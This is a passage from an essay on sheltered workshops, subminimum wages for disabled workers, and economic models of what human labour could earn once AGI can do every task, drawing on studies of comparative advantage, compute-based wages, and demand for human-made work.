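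The programme had a budget of €7.4 million, or about €66,000 for each of the 112 people who became eligible. Much of this would have been spent on unemployment benefits anyway. The employment service's spending rose by 28 percent at first. Participants' extra income fully matched this increase, and costs fell after 18 months as more people moved into unsubsidised jobs. The guarantee did not appear to destroy other jobs in the town.

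### Which benefits need a job

A regular commitment seems to be enough to give people daily structure. More than 90 percent of American retirees are satisfied with their lives, according to Chan and colleagues, and about 70 percent of people go through retirement with little change in wellbeing. Older people who volunteer, even for an hour or two a week, tend to have better health and a stronger sense of purpose, though this may be partly because healthier people are more likely to volunteer.

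People do not seem to need a job to have company either. European surveys found that unemployed people do not necessarily see less of their friends and family, and that they drop out of clubs and outings largely because of the cost. This may be less true of someone with an intellectual disability who cannot travel alone and whose friends all attend the same workshop. That person needs somewhere to meet friends and a way to get there, which a day centre could also provide.

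People can develop and maintain some skills without a job. Early retirement appears to cause some decline in memory and thinking, so using one's abilities matters, but classes and hobbies can exercise them too. Cimera's comparison of former workshop clients with other supported employees suggested that workshops were not especially good at teaching skills for ordinary jobs.

Relief for carers depends on how many hours someone else reliably looks after the person they care for. A day programme can provide as much relief as a workshop, but a coached job of ten hours a week provides less than either. Neither the refugee studies nor the Marienthal evaluation measured this benefit, although it is one of the main reasons families defend workshops.

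Status is harder to replace because it depends on what other people expect. In a German study that Chan and colleagues describe, unemployed people became more satisfied with their lives when they reached retirement age and officially retired, although their income and daily routine hardly changed. Retirement had given them an accepted reason for not working. A British study found that unemployed people suffer less when their partner or many others in their region are also out of work. Disabled people may already have an accepted reason not to work, but if the reason is that others think them incapable, it can lower their status.

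The evidence on feeling useful is mixed. Older volunteers report a stronger sense of purpose, but the refugees gained almost nothing from unpaid work. Older volunteers usually choose a cause, often after decades of earning, whereas the researchers assigned the refugees a task. For people who have never had a paid job, a wage may be the most convincing sign that somebody values their work.

### The dispute over workshops

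Hugo Dwyer of VOR, the group that wants to keep certificates, told Disability Scoop that nobody has to work in a sheltered workshop. He wants researchers to measure satisfaction and personal growth as well as employment. Research on other groups supports his emphasis on choice. People who choose to retire fare better than people who are forced to, even after accounting for health and income. In one study of mothers, those who stayed at home but wanted a job were the worst adjusted, behind even those who worked because they needed the money but would rather have stayed at home. Closing a workshop could therefore harm people who like it there, even if outsiders would consider their new arrangement better.

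Critics reply that a choice means little without a real alternative. Few workshop employees leave for ordinary jobs, many families fear losing benefits, and a person can be content with the only workplace they have ever known. This objection is a good reason to let people try an ordinary job with a guaranteed right to return, as Samhall does, but a weaker reason to overrule those who have tried one and prefer the workshop.

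NACDD, the national association of American councils on developmental disabilities, argues that certificates allowing subminimum wages reinforce the stereotype that disabled people are less capable. This is the critics' strongest argument because, if it is right, the certificates also harm disabled people outside the workshops, and workshop workers' consent does not answer that objection. The US Commission on Civil Rights (2020) and the UN disability committee, in its General Comment No. 8 (2022), have also objected to segregation and unequal pay.

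Defenders of workshops can reply that closing them does not end segregation. Many of the former certificate workers tracked in Colorado and Oregon entered Medicaid programmes without jobs, where they may spend the day mostly with other disabled people and earn nothing. NACDD accepts that repeal needs funding and asks for more money for coaching and vocational rehabilitation at the same time.

Pay can be unfair even when the worker chose the workplace. If the companionship and routine of a job are worth $4 an hour to a worker, an employer with no competitors can pay $4 an hour less and the worker will still come. Harvard Kennedy School's *The Psychosocial Value of Employment*, a summary of the first refugee experiment, concludes that people this willing to work for nothing need legal protection such as a wage floor. Raising the wage can still end the job if nobody covers the extra cost. But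 Sweden pays negotiated wages in sheltered jobs, so a government can correct the pay without first settling the argument about segregation.

### When work deserves a subsidy

In *Preparing for the (Non-Existent?) Future of Work*, the economists Korinek and Juelfs (2022) ask who should keep working as machines produce more and human labour becomes less valuable. They look for the arrangement that maximizes total welfare, and first assume that people work only for what they produce. Under that assumption, a person should stop working once their free time is worth more than the extra output. The least productive people should stop first, because they give up as much free time as anyone else but produce less. Everyone would receive the same income, whether or not they worked. Many welfare systems do the opposite, requiring people with low productivity to work for their benefits.

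Korinek and Juelfs then consider the benefits of work other than pay. Someone who enjoys a job enough should keep doing it even if the output is worthless. But enjoyment alone does not justify a subsidy, because people already take it into account when deciding whether to work. A person with enough other income can accept a low wage, or none, for a job they like.

A subsidy is justified when a job benefits other people, or when it benefits workers in ways they fail to anticipate. With each benefit expressed in money, their formula amounts to:

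subsidy = benefit to others + (actual benefit to the worker − benefit the worker expects)

Suppose an hour of work gives a man company and purpose worth €6 to him, but he expects only €4 worth. His neighbours gain €3 because he is happier and easier to live with. The right subsidy is €3 + (€6 − €4), or €5 an hour. It excludes the €4 he expects because he already considers that when deciding whether to work. If his work also harmed others, for instance by adding to traffic, the subsidy would be smaller and could become a tax.

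The refugees' willingness to give up money for work suggests that people notice many of the benefits themselves. Studies of lottery winners in the United States and Sweden suggest the same, since 85 to 89 percent kept working, although many took time off or worked fewer hours. But the refugees chose after eight weeks in the job. Someone who has never worked may not know about these benefits, which is a better argument for subsidising a trial period than for subsidising a job indefinitely.

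Relief for carers benefits people other than the worker, so it can justify public money, but that money could fund a day programme instead. The gains to the refugees' wives raise the same problem, because giving their husbands cash helped the wives almost as much.

The analysis assumes that a worker's output is never worth less than nothing, but the New York workshop lost money even before it paid wages. Workers who valued such a place would have to pay to attend, as people pay for a pottery class. That is reasonable if everyone has a generous income, but otherwise only people with money could afford to work.

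Korinek and Juelfs favour an unconditional basic income and expect that, in the long run, society can find better ways to provide what people now get from work. They accept that governments may need to support jobs during the transition, because people brought up to value hard work may never fully adjust.

Their proposed order of leaving work is troubling for disabled people. If the least productive people stop first, they will be jobless while most others still work, which is when joblessness most damages a person's status. The formula could count that damage as a harm that other people's work causes them, but the simple model that has them stop first leaves it out. Chan and colleagues warn that if automation affects only some people, the expectation to work will probably survive and keep hurting those without jobs.

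### A job that a machine could do for free

Suppose a man packs shampoo bottles into boxes. He knows that the machine beside him could do it faster, with fewer mistakes and at no cost. The manager leaves the machine off so that the man can have a job.

He still has a routine and colleagues, and his parents still have their day free. But the customers gain nothing from his work, because they would get their shampoo anyway. If he was proud of the job because people depended on him, he has lost that reason. The manager could hide the machine from him, but then he would feel useful only because he was being deceived.

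Workshop employees who did jobs that industry had long since automated were in a similar position, though those machines cost money and the workers may not have known about them.

A worker's wage could still make him useful to his family. The refugee men with jobs felt more valuable at home, and there was little sign that they benefited because their work served the community. But men who received cash without working felt less valuable, so the effect depends heavily on whether the worker and his family regard the money as earned. The experiment cannot settle this, because the researchers told participants that their records would help aid agencies plan services.

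State jobs in the Gulf countries offer another imperfect comparison. Gulf governments long used public employment partly as a form of welfare. Across Arab countries, public employees report being happier than private-sector employees, which Chan and colleagues attribute to job security, better pay and lighter workloads. People may therefore be content in jobs that no market would support, at least when the terms are generous. But these employees had no reason to think a free machine could replace them.

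Being useful is easier when the person receiving help wants it from a human. An elderly woman who looks forward to a neighbour's visit may not want a machine instead, even one that converses well. The Marienthal programme paid some people to support elderly residents in their daily lives. Relatives and volunteers do such work unpaid, but a wage would give the visitor an income and some recognition. A government that wanted people to feel useful would do better to pay for those visits than to keep a packing machine switched off so that people could do its work.

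## What people could earn when machines can do every task

The packing machine in that example cost nothing to run. Real machines use chips, electricity and equipment, so a person who does the same work can earn up to what the machine would have cost. That cost depends on how fast the supply of machine labour can grow and on what stays scarce. A person can earn more than that if buyers will pay extra for a human.

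### Comparative advantage

Economists who expect people to keep working often start from comparative advantage. According to this principle, two producers make more in total if each concentrates on the work for which it gives up the least other output, even when one is better at everything. Suppose a firm has one machine and one worker, each available for ten hours a day.

| | Reports written per hour | Boxes packed per hour | Reports given up per box |
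|---|---|---|---|
| Machine | 100 | 20 | 5 |
| Worker | 1 | 10 | 0.1 |

The machine is better than the worker at both packing boxes and writing reports. Suppose the firm has to pack 100 boxes a day. The machine would take five hours to pack them, and it could have written 500 reports in that time. The worker would take ten hours but could have written only ten reports.

Each hour the worker spends packing frees half an hour of the machine's time. If reports sell for $2 each, that half-hour is worth $100, so the firm could pay the worker almost $100 an hour and still profit. Both sides can gain from the trade as long as the better producer is scarce.

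Now suppose the firm can rent as many identical machines as it wants for $1 an hour. Nothing in the table changes, and the worker still has a comparative advantage in packing. But half an hour of machine time now costs 50 cents, and the firm will not pay the worker more than that. *On comparative advantage and AGI*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes the general point that no law of economics guarantees a job for everyone who wants one, or pay above any particular level.

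### Wages measured in compute

*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) applies similar reasoning to a whole economy. Pascual Restrepo is an economist at Yale and sits on an advisory council to the AI company Anthropic. His model assumes that AGI can do every kind of work with a finite amount of compute, and that the supply of compute keeps growing without limit. Compute here means the computing resources needed to run AI systems plus, for physical work, the energy that machines use.

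Restrepo divides work into bottleneck and supplementary work. An economy needs ever more bottleneck work to keep growing, and if the supply stays fixed, its price rises without limit. His examples include producing food and energy, moving goods and advancing science. Supplementary work is useful, but the economy can grow without more of it. He suggests that this category may include arts and crafts, hospitality, customer support and academic economics.

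He proves that machines eventually take on all the bottleneck work, although people may do some of it alongside them. If people made all the deliveries and machines did everything else, factories would produce more and more as compute grew, but the number of people would still limit deliveries. The price of a delivery would rise until using machines for deliveries became profitable too. The same happens in trade between a very large country and a tiny one, where the large country makes both goods and its costs set their prices.

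Once machines can do all the bottleneck work, total output follows a simple formula:

output = A × (Q + H)

Q is the amount of compute, H is the extra compute it would take to replace everyone's work, and A is what one unit of compute produces. (The full version adds a term for supplementary work that only people do.) A worker's wage is then:

wage = A × compute needed to replace the worker

The compute counted here is the amount needed to replace a worker at the task hardest for machines, because the worker saves the most compute there. Suppose an economy has ten workers, each could be replaced by one unit of compute, and a unit produces $20 worth of goods an hour.

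| Units of compute | Output per hour | Hourly wage | Workers' share of income |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $400 | $20 | 50% |
| 90 | $2,000 | $20 | 10% |
| 990 | $20,000 | $20 | 1% |

Today, better equipment usually makes workers more productive and raises their pay. But in Restrepo's model, adding compute eventually stops raising wages, and nearly all income goes to the owners of the compute. People in supplementary jobs earn less than it would cost to replace them, because otherwise firms would automate their work.

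The model also implies, more hopefully, that total wages end up at least as high as they would have been without any AI. If they were lower, a representative group of workers could set up a separate economy without AI, produce what they used to, and be better off.

Restrepo's proof applies to total earnings, so many people could lose as long as others gained more. It also compares full automation with no AI at all. In *Discussion*, a published response, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) say it is unclear whether workers would gain by moving from today's partial automation to full automation. They note that wages have tended to fall when machines took over workers' most expert tasks. The separate economy would also need land and energy, and might have to outbid AI companies for them. Restrepo accepts that his proof fails in that case, though he expects AI to help increase the supply of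 both.

*Data-Driven Automation* (2026) reaches a bleaker version of Restrepo's result by assuming that AI learns from the work people do. In the model, people move into the jobs for which AI has the least training data. This may help their wages for a while, but their work also produces the data AI needs to learn those jobs.

### How fast machine labour can multiply

In Restrepo's model, wages change smoothly if compute is the main constraint, because firms automate one task after another as they can afford the compute. If compute is plentiful and AI's abilities are the constraint, firms automate each task as soon as a machine can do it. People who can still do something machines can't may earn a large premium for a time. When machines can do the last of those tasks, these people's pay drops at once to the cost of the compute that replaces them.

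Compute was still scarce in 2023. Restrepo cites estimates that the world's computers could carry out about 10²¹ operations a second that year, while a human brain performs the equivalent of 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸. If replacing a person took as much computing as a brain does, those computers could have replaced between 1,000 and 100,000 people.

More efficient software can multiply machine labour without new chips. Thompson and colleagues report that better algorithms between 2014 and 2023 improved language models as much as 22,000 times more compute would have. But they expect progress to become harder, because chip performance per dollar has been improving more slowly and algorithms have theoretical limits.

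A 2024 analysis of tasks that computer vision could already do estimated that employing people would remain cost-effective for decades, even if the cost of automation halved every year. But the estimate covers only computer vision, and a general-purpose system could spread its development costs over many more tasks.

### Land, energy and subsistence

Wages hold up in Restrepo's model because nothing is scarce except compute and human skill. Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, considers what happens when other things are scarce too. Matthew Barnett wrote the essay for Epoch AI, an organisation that studies trends in AI. He uses a standard equation for a country's output, which might look like this:

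output = technology × labour^0.5 × capital^0.3 × land^0.2

The exponents are made up, but they add up to one, as in Barnett's version. Labour includes AGI, and capital means things like factories and roads. In a competitive market, the wage equals what one more worker would add to output. If the wage starts at $20 an hour, the equation gives these results:

| Change | New wage |
|---|---|
| 100 times as much labour | $2 |
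| 100 times as much labour and capital | about $8 |
| The same, with technology 2.5 times as productive | about $20 |
| 100 times as much labour, capital and land | $20 |

Barnett thinks wages could crash soon after AGI arrives if AI systems multiply faster than physical capital. The world's supply of compute has been doubling every few years, whereas doubling the American rail network would be a huge undertaking. But AGI could speed up construction and research, and he thinks new technology could plausibly keep wages rising for many years.

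He does not expect that to last, because technology has physical limits. Even 1 percent growth a year would make the economy about 10¹²⁹ times as productive after 30,000 years. Once progress slows, more AI systems would compete for the same land and energy, and wages would fall.

Before the Industrial Revolution, wages could not stay below subsistence for long, because people starved and labour became scarcer. AI systems that need less energy than a human body could keep running at wages too low to feed a person. Barnett guesses that there is a one in three chance of wages falling below subsistence within 20 years, and a two in three chance within 100. These odds do not come from the equation. He adds that people could still live well on dividends, welfare or charity.

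### Tabarrok's reply

The economics writer Maxwell Tabarrok argues the opposite in *AGI will not make labor worthless*. He points out that ordinary workers' pay has risen over the centuries, even as population growth and better transport brought them into competition with a growing number of more capable people. Highly skilled people had more valuable work to do than assembly-line jobs, and he expects the same to be true of AI.

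The weakness of this comparison is that a skilled person takes about 20 years to raise and educate, while a company can start another copy of an AI system as soon as it has the hardware to run it. A busy surgeon has to give up surgery to work on an assembly line, but the owner of an AI surgeon can run a second copy for the other job. Readers of Tabarrok's essay thought the central question was whether AGI could become so cheap and easy to scale that paying a person would never be worthwhile. According to one of them, Tabarrok conceded that comparative advantage guarantees that people will have work, but not that the work will pay for food.

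Tabarrok also argues that AI is not a perfect substitute for people, because it would have to be better than them by the same factor at everything. If AI can replace 1,000 programmers but only two economists, people can specialise in economics, and having more AI makes their work more productive. But the machine in the packing example was also an imperfect substitute. It was 100 times better than the worker at writing reports and only twice as good at packing boxes, and the worker's pay still fell to 50 cents. Tabarrok acknowledges that people could produce more and earn less if AI made their products cheap enough.

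AI's effect on pay depends on how easily employers can switch between human and AI labour when their relative prices change, which economists call the elasticity of substitution. *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026) finds that more AI raises wages if this elasticity is below about 3, and reduces workers' share of income if it is above 1. Between those values, workers earn more but receive a smaller share of total income.

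*Resolving the automation paradox* (2026) explains how both can happen. The average wage is output per worker multiplied by workers' share of income, so if output per worker doubles from $100 to $200 and the share falls from 60 to 40 percent, pay rises from $60 to $80. In this model, wages peak at a certain share, so automation that pushes the share below that point makes workers poorer.

Tabarrok notes that the elasticity of substitution between workers with and without college degrees is just under 2. If AI were no closer a substitute for workers than these two groups are for each other, wages would rise. But AGI can by definition do any job, so it could be a much closer substitute.

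### What happened to horses

People debating this question often compare workers to horses. *You are not a horse* (Albrecht, 2026) reports that the number of horses in the United States rose from 4.3 million in 1840 to 27.3 million in 1920. By 1960 only about 3 million horses and mules were left on farms. Horses multiplied for eighty years while steam engines and railways spread, and their numbers collapsed only when motor vehicles and tractors could do most of their work. Rising demand for human work today is therefore weak evidence about what will happen once machines can do all of it.

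Tabarrok replies that engines beat horses by about the same margin at every job, whereas AI's advantage over people varies from job to job. He adds that people can use new technology, as farmers did when they learned to drive tractors. His critics answer that horses did have some advantages over engines, such as feeding themselves and finding their own way home, but most horses were still replaced because factories could make engines so cheaply. Unlike horses, people can learn new jobs, but AGI could learn those jobs too.

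*Learning more from horse employment history*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, simulates this race with a toy model. In the model, people can stay fully employed if the technology that makes them more productive keeps up with the technology that replaces them. If the first improves by 1 or 2 percent a year and the second by more than 10 percent, human labour eventually becomes obsolete.

The most important difference is that people own things, including the machines. Ownership could give them an income even if nobody needed their work. But it raises wages only if the owners spend their money on things that other people make or do.

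The economist Brian Albrecht bases his argument on that spending. He argues that the demand for labour would disappear only if none of the money people spend could reach a human worker at any stage of production. Suppose AI takes over everything in industries that account for 85 percent of spending, and workers receive 30 percent of what people spend on the rest. Workers' share of all income would then be 0.15 × 0.30, or 4.5 percent. If their share today is about 60 percent, the economy would have to grow to about 13 times its current size to keep total wages the same. Growth on that scale is possible with AGI, but Albrecht's two percentages are assumptions, and a few stars could earn most of the wages.

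### The wage ceiling

None of these models includes the cost of having a person around. Suppose a machine can do what a person does in an hour for M dollars. Hiring the person costs the wage plus E, the extra cost of using a person, such as supervision, errors, delay and space. An employer who cares only about cost will hire the person if the wage plus E is no more than M, so the most it would pay is:

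wage ceiling = M − E

This is the same calculation as net output in a workshop, except that the machine's cost now sets the value of the work. The packer in the earlier example packs half as much per hour as the machine, so M is half the machine's hourly rent. The table assumes E is $3 and adds a second worker who packs at half the first packer's speed.

| Machine rent per hour | Machine's cost for the packer's hourly output | Packer's wage ceiling | Half-speed worker's wage ceiling |
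|---|---|---|---|
| $40 | $20 | $17 | $7 |
| $10 | $5 | $2 | −$0.50 |
| $1 | $0.50 | −$2.50 | −$2.75 |

If a machine can do an hour of the packer's work for $20, the packer can earn a reasonable wage. If the machine can do it for $5, the employer can pay the packer at most $2 an hour after covering the other costs of employment, and would lose $5.25 an hour by paying the federal minimum wage of $7.25. At 50 cents, the employer would lose money even if the packer worked for nothing.

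Comparative advantage still formally holds in the bottom row. For every box packed, the machine gives up five reports and the packer gives up a tenth of a report, whatever the rent. But the textbook principle compares only what each producer gives up, and leaves out any cost of employing someone beyond the wage. Restrepo's model leaves out those costs too, which is why its wages never fall below zero. When E is larger than M, employing the packer uses up more than the packer produces.

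As machines get cheaper, the ceiling on pay reaches zero sooner for slower workers. A packer working at half speed produces half the value but adds the same $3 in extra costs, so at a machine cost of $20 the ceiling is $7 instead of $17. The half-speed packer's ceiling reaches zero when the machine's cost falls to $6, while the full-speed packer's doesn't reach zero until the cost falls to $3.

The extra cost probably won't stay at $3. AI could supervise people and catch their mistakes more cheaply than human managers do. But delays could cost more if fast machines had to wait for a slow person, and floor space could become more expensive if data centres competed for the same land.

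A low wage also buys more when goods are cheap. If machine labour and everything people buy became 40 times cheaper, 50 cents would buy what $20 does now. If the extra cost also fell from $3 to 7.5 cents, the packer's ceiling would be 42.5 cents, which would buy what $17 does now. Wages in Restrepo's model can therefore keep their purchasing power even as machine labour becomes very cheap. The scarcity of land and energy that Barnett describes would undermine this by keeping food and housing expensive and by keeping up the cost of the space a worker needs.

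### When buyers want a person

Some customers will pay more because a person does the work. That premium raises the ceiling:

wage ceiling = M + premium − E

If a machine could visit an elderly woman for 50 cents an hour, but she would pay $15 an hour more for a human visitor, the visitor could earn up to $15.50 an hour. The $15 premium depends on what she wants and can afford, so it need not fall when machines get cheaper.

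People may want a human to do some work even when a machine could do it. A hand-carved table or a symphony can seem more beautiful to someone who knows that a person made it. Audiences watch sport and chess for the human achievement, and they still watch human chess players decades after a computer first beat the world champion. A dying patient may want company from someone who can feel for them, and a machine might only imitate that feeling. Many people also think a human ought to decide whether to send someone to prison, even if a machine would judge the case more accurately.

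*Don't write off human labor yet* notes that Korinek and Juelfs call jobs that people keep only because they are human "nostalgic" work, a term that suggests the taste for it may fade. Restrepo expects people to choose quality over a human touch in many cases, and asks whether parents would really keep a sick child from a far better AI doctor because it lacked that touch. This is persuasive when people mainly want a result, such as a correct diagnosis, but less so when they are paying for a person's presence. Thompson and colleagues give the example of athletes, whose struggle is much of what makes sport worth watching.

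The economist Alex Imas argues in *What will be scarce?* that such work could become a large part of the economy. As people get richer, they spend a growing share of their money on things like restaurants, education and entertainment. Imas cites research attributing more than 75 percent of the historical shift between farming, manufacturing and services to rising incomes, and the rest to changing prices. He also describes how Starbucks tried to run its cafés with more automation and fewer staff, decided this was a mistake, and began hiring more baristas.

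In an experiment by Imas and Graelin Mandel, people bid for art prints. They bid 44 percent more for a human-made print when it was the only copy, but only 21 percent more for an AI-generated one. They seemed to assume that anything AI had helped to make could easily be copied.

Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *Creative destruction*, found no such preference in a market for simple computer games. Their three studies involved 1,025 people. Some designed games by instructing an AI coding agent, and an AI working alone made other games. Players then said how much they would pay to play each game instead of a basic version, knowing that they might have to pay it.

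In the first study, players offered an average of 47 cents for the AI's games and 37 cents for people's. Games by creative professionals did better than amateurs' games but worse than the AI's. Across the studies, players offered 6.8 cents more for the AI's games when they did not know who had designed them and 6.0 cents more when they did. The gap between those two figures could easily be due to chance. Telling players that their money would go to the human designer made no difference. Most designers had enjoyed the work and felt proud of their games, and they had expected to beat the AI.

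The two experiments may be compatible. All the games were easy to copy, and AI had written the code even for those designed by people. If any involvement of AI removes much of the appeal of human work, a person who directs an AI may earn no premium. Players also have no contact with a game's designer, so the result is weak evidence about nurses or waiters.

In a survey of more than 2,400 people reported in *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026), the typical respondent would pay $8.99 a month for AI help at work but only $2 for AI emotional support. The difference may be because people want emotional support from a human, but they may also be used to getting it free from friends, or may not want it at all.

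Even a lasting preference for human services might support fewer jobs over time. Philip Trammell argues in Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026) that workers' share of income falls towards zero in every standard model with sufficiently advanced automation. According to Albrecht's summary, Trammell doubts that a taste for human services would prevent this, because AI would keep inventing new products that compete for people's money, and an evening at a human concert would mean missing something better that AI has made. Trammell compares this to Coca-Cola, whose original drink once had half of the American soda market. Its share fell below 20 percent as new drinks appeared, although many customers stayed loyal.

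The number of jobs also depends on how many customers one person can serve. Millions of people can watch the same chess match, but a visitor can keep only one lonely person company at a time. Care, teaching and companionship could therefore employ far more people than sport or art, if the people who want these services can pay for them.

### Employment so far

The share of American workers who use AI in their jobs doubled to 40 percent between 2023 and 2025, according to figures that Conlon and Schwardmann cite. But Albrecht wrote in May 2026 that AI was only starting to replace people even at individual tasks.

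He also found that workers receive 67 percent of the value added in the American industries that buy the most software, compared with 55 percent in those that buy the least. Earlier digital tools therefore did not drive labour out of the industries that used them most. But AGI, unlike those tools, would not need people to design, operate and correct it.

Forecasts for the next few years differ widely. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), produced for Anthropic's research institute, models three paths to 2030. In the mildest, AI raises unemployment by a tenth of a percentage point. *Artificial Intelligence and Technological Unemployment* (Wang and Wong, 2026) models AI that learns from workers and replaces them if they and their employer cannot agree on new terms. With American data, the model implies that productivity triples and employment falls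 by 23 percent, with half of the job loss in the first five years.

Displaced workers may also find jobs in the AI industry. In *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (2026), all the workers whom AI can replace eventually move into building it. AGI would remove that option too, because it could also do that work.

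## Does the comparison with disabled workers hold?

A packer who costs more to have on the floor than a machine that does the same packing is in much the same position as the New York workshop's employees, whose work lost money even before wages. *On Comparative Advantage & AGI*, an essay by charlesd353, extends that position to everyone. It points out that some people with cognitive disabilities could sell their labour on an open market only for far less than the minimum wage. Beside sufficiently capable AI, it says, "we are all cognitively and physically disabled individuals", at least in terms of what an employer would pay. If AI labour is also cheap and easy to multiply, the price of human labour should in theory approach zero.

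With the history of sheltered work added, the full argument has four steps:

1. Most people would produce less than the available alternative, which is AI.
2. Pay matched to output would then be too low to live on.
3. In the past, workers in that position kept their jobs only because someone else covered the shortfall.
4. Most people would therefore keep their jobs only if someone covered theirs.

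The essay is about income. charlesd353 wants to share the proceeds of AI through larger welfare systems or direct rights to AI profits, and does not ask who would keep people in jobs.

### Low output and badly designed jobs

Low ratings often came from the job rather than the person, as in Prior's case. Teaching can matter as much as the choice of job. *The Effectiveness of Rehabilitation Interventions on the Employment and Functioning of People*, a research review, describes two women with intellectual disabilities learning to clean restrooms at a restaurant and hotel complex. They did 13 to 54 percent of the steps without help before a specialist trained them on site, and 81 to 92 percent during the training.

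Employers also judge people by rules they haven't explained. Curry, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Workplace Ambiguity and Technology Support for Autistic and IDD Workers*, interviewed 11 relatives and support professionals of workers who are autistic or have intellectual and developmental disabilities (IDD). They found that employers typically explained an expectation only after a worker had acted on a guess. *Workplace Accommodations and Employment Outcomes Among Employees With Autism* summarises an Australian survey of 149 autistic adults. The quarter who had adjustments, such as written instructions or flexible hours, had about three times the odds of being in a suitable job. The adjustments may not explain the whole difference, because employers who offer them are probably better in other ways.

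All of this brings people closer to the standard set by other human workers. A woman who can do 92 percent of the steps in cleaning a restroom may well keep a cleaning job if the alternative is another human cleaner. She would have much less chance against a machine that did every step for a few cents.

So far, machines have not displaced the least productive people first. Vu and Yin (2026), in *Automation and Disability*, estimated how industrial robots affected employment in 722 American local labour markets between 1993 and 2014. Employment fell by 3.4 percentage points among disabled people and 3.7 points among others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. It fell more, by about 5.5 points, among people with impaired sight or hearing. People with cognitive difficulties, the group most like today's certificate workers, showed no significant loss, probably because few of them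 did the machine operation and visual inspection that robots took over. The figures for these groups are less certain because the 1990 census did not ask about sight, hearing or cognition. AGI, however, would leave no group protected by the kind of work it does.

### AI as an aid to weaker workers

AI could also help people produce more. The best evidence for disabled workers comes from a Chinese food delivery platform, which in mid-2022 gave deaf and hard-of-hearing couriers a tool that phones customers for them. A courier who cannot get into a building can have it ask for the door code in a natural-sounding voice. *Empowering Inclusive Work* (Chen, Hoffman and colleagues, 2026) compared these couriers with others before and after the change. The tool closed a third of the 10 percent gap in hourly pay, two of the researchers said in an interview with the Hoover Institution (2026). It also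 closed about three-quarters of the gap in speed at the customer's end and two-thirds of the gap in bad ratings, for which couriers pay fines. Couriers with profound hearing loss gained the most.

Other results are less clear. *Equal Access, Unequal Gains?* (Sesari, Mogos and colleagues, 2026) followed 199 software developers who mention a disability on their profiles on GitHub, a site for sharing code. Their activity showed no broad rise or fall after GitHub made its AI assistant free in December 2024. The data don't show which developers used the assistant, so the study is weak evidence either way. In *Working with the Machine* (Shock and Silverman, 2026), a survey for the American Foundation for the Blind, 56 percent of workers said AI made their jobs easier and 44 percent said it made them harder. About a third of the disabled workers used AI to describe images, and a quarter used it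 for captions.

The same survey found that AI can keep disabled people out of work. Among job applicants who had taken automated tests or interviews, 15 percent of disabled people reported trouble other than running out of time, compared with 5 percent of others. One blind applicant, warned not to have any other programs open, turned off the screen reader and hired a friend to click the buttons. Monitoring software flagged a worker's extra breaks as underperformance, although they were an agreed accommodation. The numbers are small and the sample was highly educated, so these findings are weak evidence about people in workshops.

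The evidence is much thinner for workers with intellectual disabilities. *Recent Technology-Aided Programs to Support Adaptive Responses* describes a screen that guided people through an 18-step assembly task, gave more detail when they struggled, and called a human coach when it could not help. All four people who tried it improved. In *Virtual Agent Tutors in Sheltered Workshops*, Leichert, Koke and colleagues (2025) were still testing whether an on-screen tutor for attention training was feasible in a German workshop.

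The couriers' tool worked so well partly because deafness interferes with only one step of the job, the phone call. AI makes the call, and the courier does everything else. If an impairment affects someone's judgement at every step, an aid may have to do most of the job, and an employer may then question whether it needs the person.

The same problem could arise for workers without disabilities. In *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (2026) asked 1,174 adults in Argentina to read several documents and write to a boss explaining a business problem. Without AI, the more educated group scored 0.55 standard deviations higher than the less educated group. With AI, the gap was 0.14. When everyone then answered questions without AI, those in the less educated group who had used AI on the task did slightly better than those who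 had not, so they had learned something from it.

AI helps weaker workers more in some jobs and stronger workers more in others. Cruces and colleagues cite a study of customer-support agents in which novices gained 30 percent or more and the most experienced gained little. They also cite a study of more than 160,000 software developers in which mainly the experienced benefited, and an experiment with Kenyan entrepreneurs in which AI advice helped the stronger businesses and hurt the weaker ones. The results may differ because a support agent can often pass on a suggested answer, while an entrepreneur has to judge which advice to follow.

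Even when AI narrows the gap between two people, that does not show that an employer needs either of them. Once an employer can run AI alone, what matters is:

person's contribution = output of person and AI together − output of AI alone

Suppose one clerk can check 100 insurance claims a day and another can check 50. Working with an AI, they check 480 and 470, so the slower clerk now produces 98 percent as much as the faster one. But if the AI alone checks 500, both clerks reduce the total, and the employer would do better without them even if they worked for free.

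Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, combined experiments from 420 papers and found this pattern on average. People with AI did better than people alone by about half a standard deviation. In the experiments that also tested AI alone, people with AI did worse than the better of people alone and AI alone, by about a third of a standard deviation. Few of the experiments tested AI alone, and picking the better of two scores after the fact makes the standard slightly too high. Results were better when people and AI handled different parts of a task, as the couriers and their tool do. That arrangement can keep people useful only while AI does some parts badly or expensively, so the first step of the argument depends on how capable and how cheap AI becomes.

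### Pay and prices

A certificate worker on $3 an hour shops in an economy where most people earn several times as much, and prices reflect those higher wages. If AI pushed down everyone's pay, many prices would fall too.

Industrial robots have had a mild version of this effect. According to research that Vu and Yin review, robots raised productivity by about 0.36 percent a year across 17 countries, but lower prices and higher demand made up for only part of the job losses. In the United States, one more robot per thousand workers cut wages by 0.42 percent.

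How much cheap goods would help depends on what a household buys. Suppose someone earns $3,000 a month and spends $1,000 on rent and $2,000 on everything else. If pay and the price of everything except rent fall by 90 percent, this person earns $300 and needs $1,200. Rent alone is now more than three times their pay. If rent fell by 90 percent too, they would be as well off as before. If Barnett is right about the scarcity of land, the first case, where rent stays the same, is more likely.

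Markets do not guarantee a living wage today either. charlesd353 notes that about a fifth of people in Africa are undernourished and about a billion cannot afford a healthy diet, even though machines have been making goods cheaper for more than a century. Pay below subsistence is therefore possible with AGI, but it does not follow from low output alone.

### Workers who were underpaid

The claim that other people always covered a shortfall is only partly true, because some disabled workers brought in more than they cost. The deaf couriers received the same rate per order as everyone else but earned less per hour because they were slower. Even before the AI tool, they were more profitable for the platform than other couriers. They worked longer hours and were much less likely to quit, which Steven Davis, who interviewed the researchers for the Hoover Institution, thought might just mean that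 they had fewer other options.

Employers and institutions have also presented work as a favour to the worker. New Politics' *A Legacy of Exploitation* describes how institutions for people with intellectual disabilities came to describe their residents' unpaid labour as therapy. The owners of the turkey-processing plant counted their own salaries as part of what they paid their disabled workers. In such cases, the workers were quite possibly subsidising the employer.

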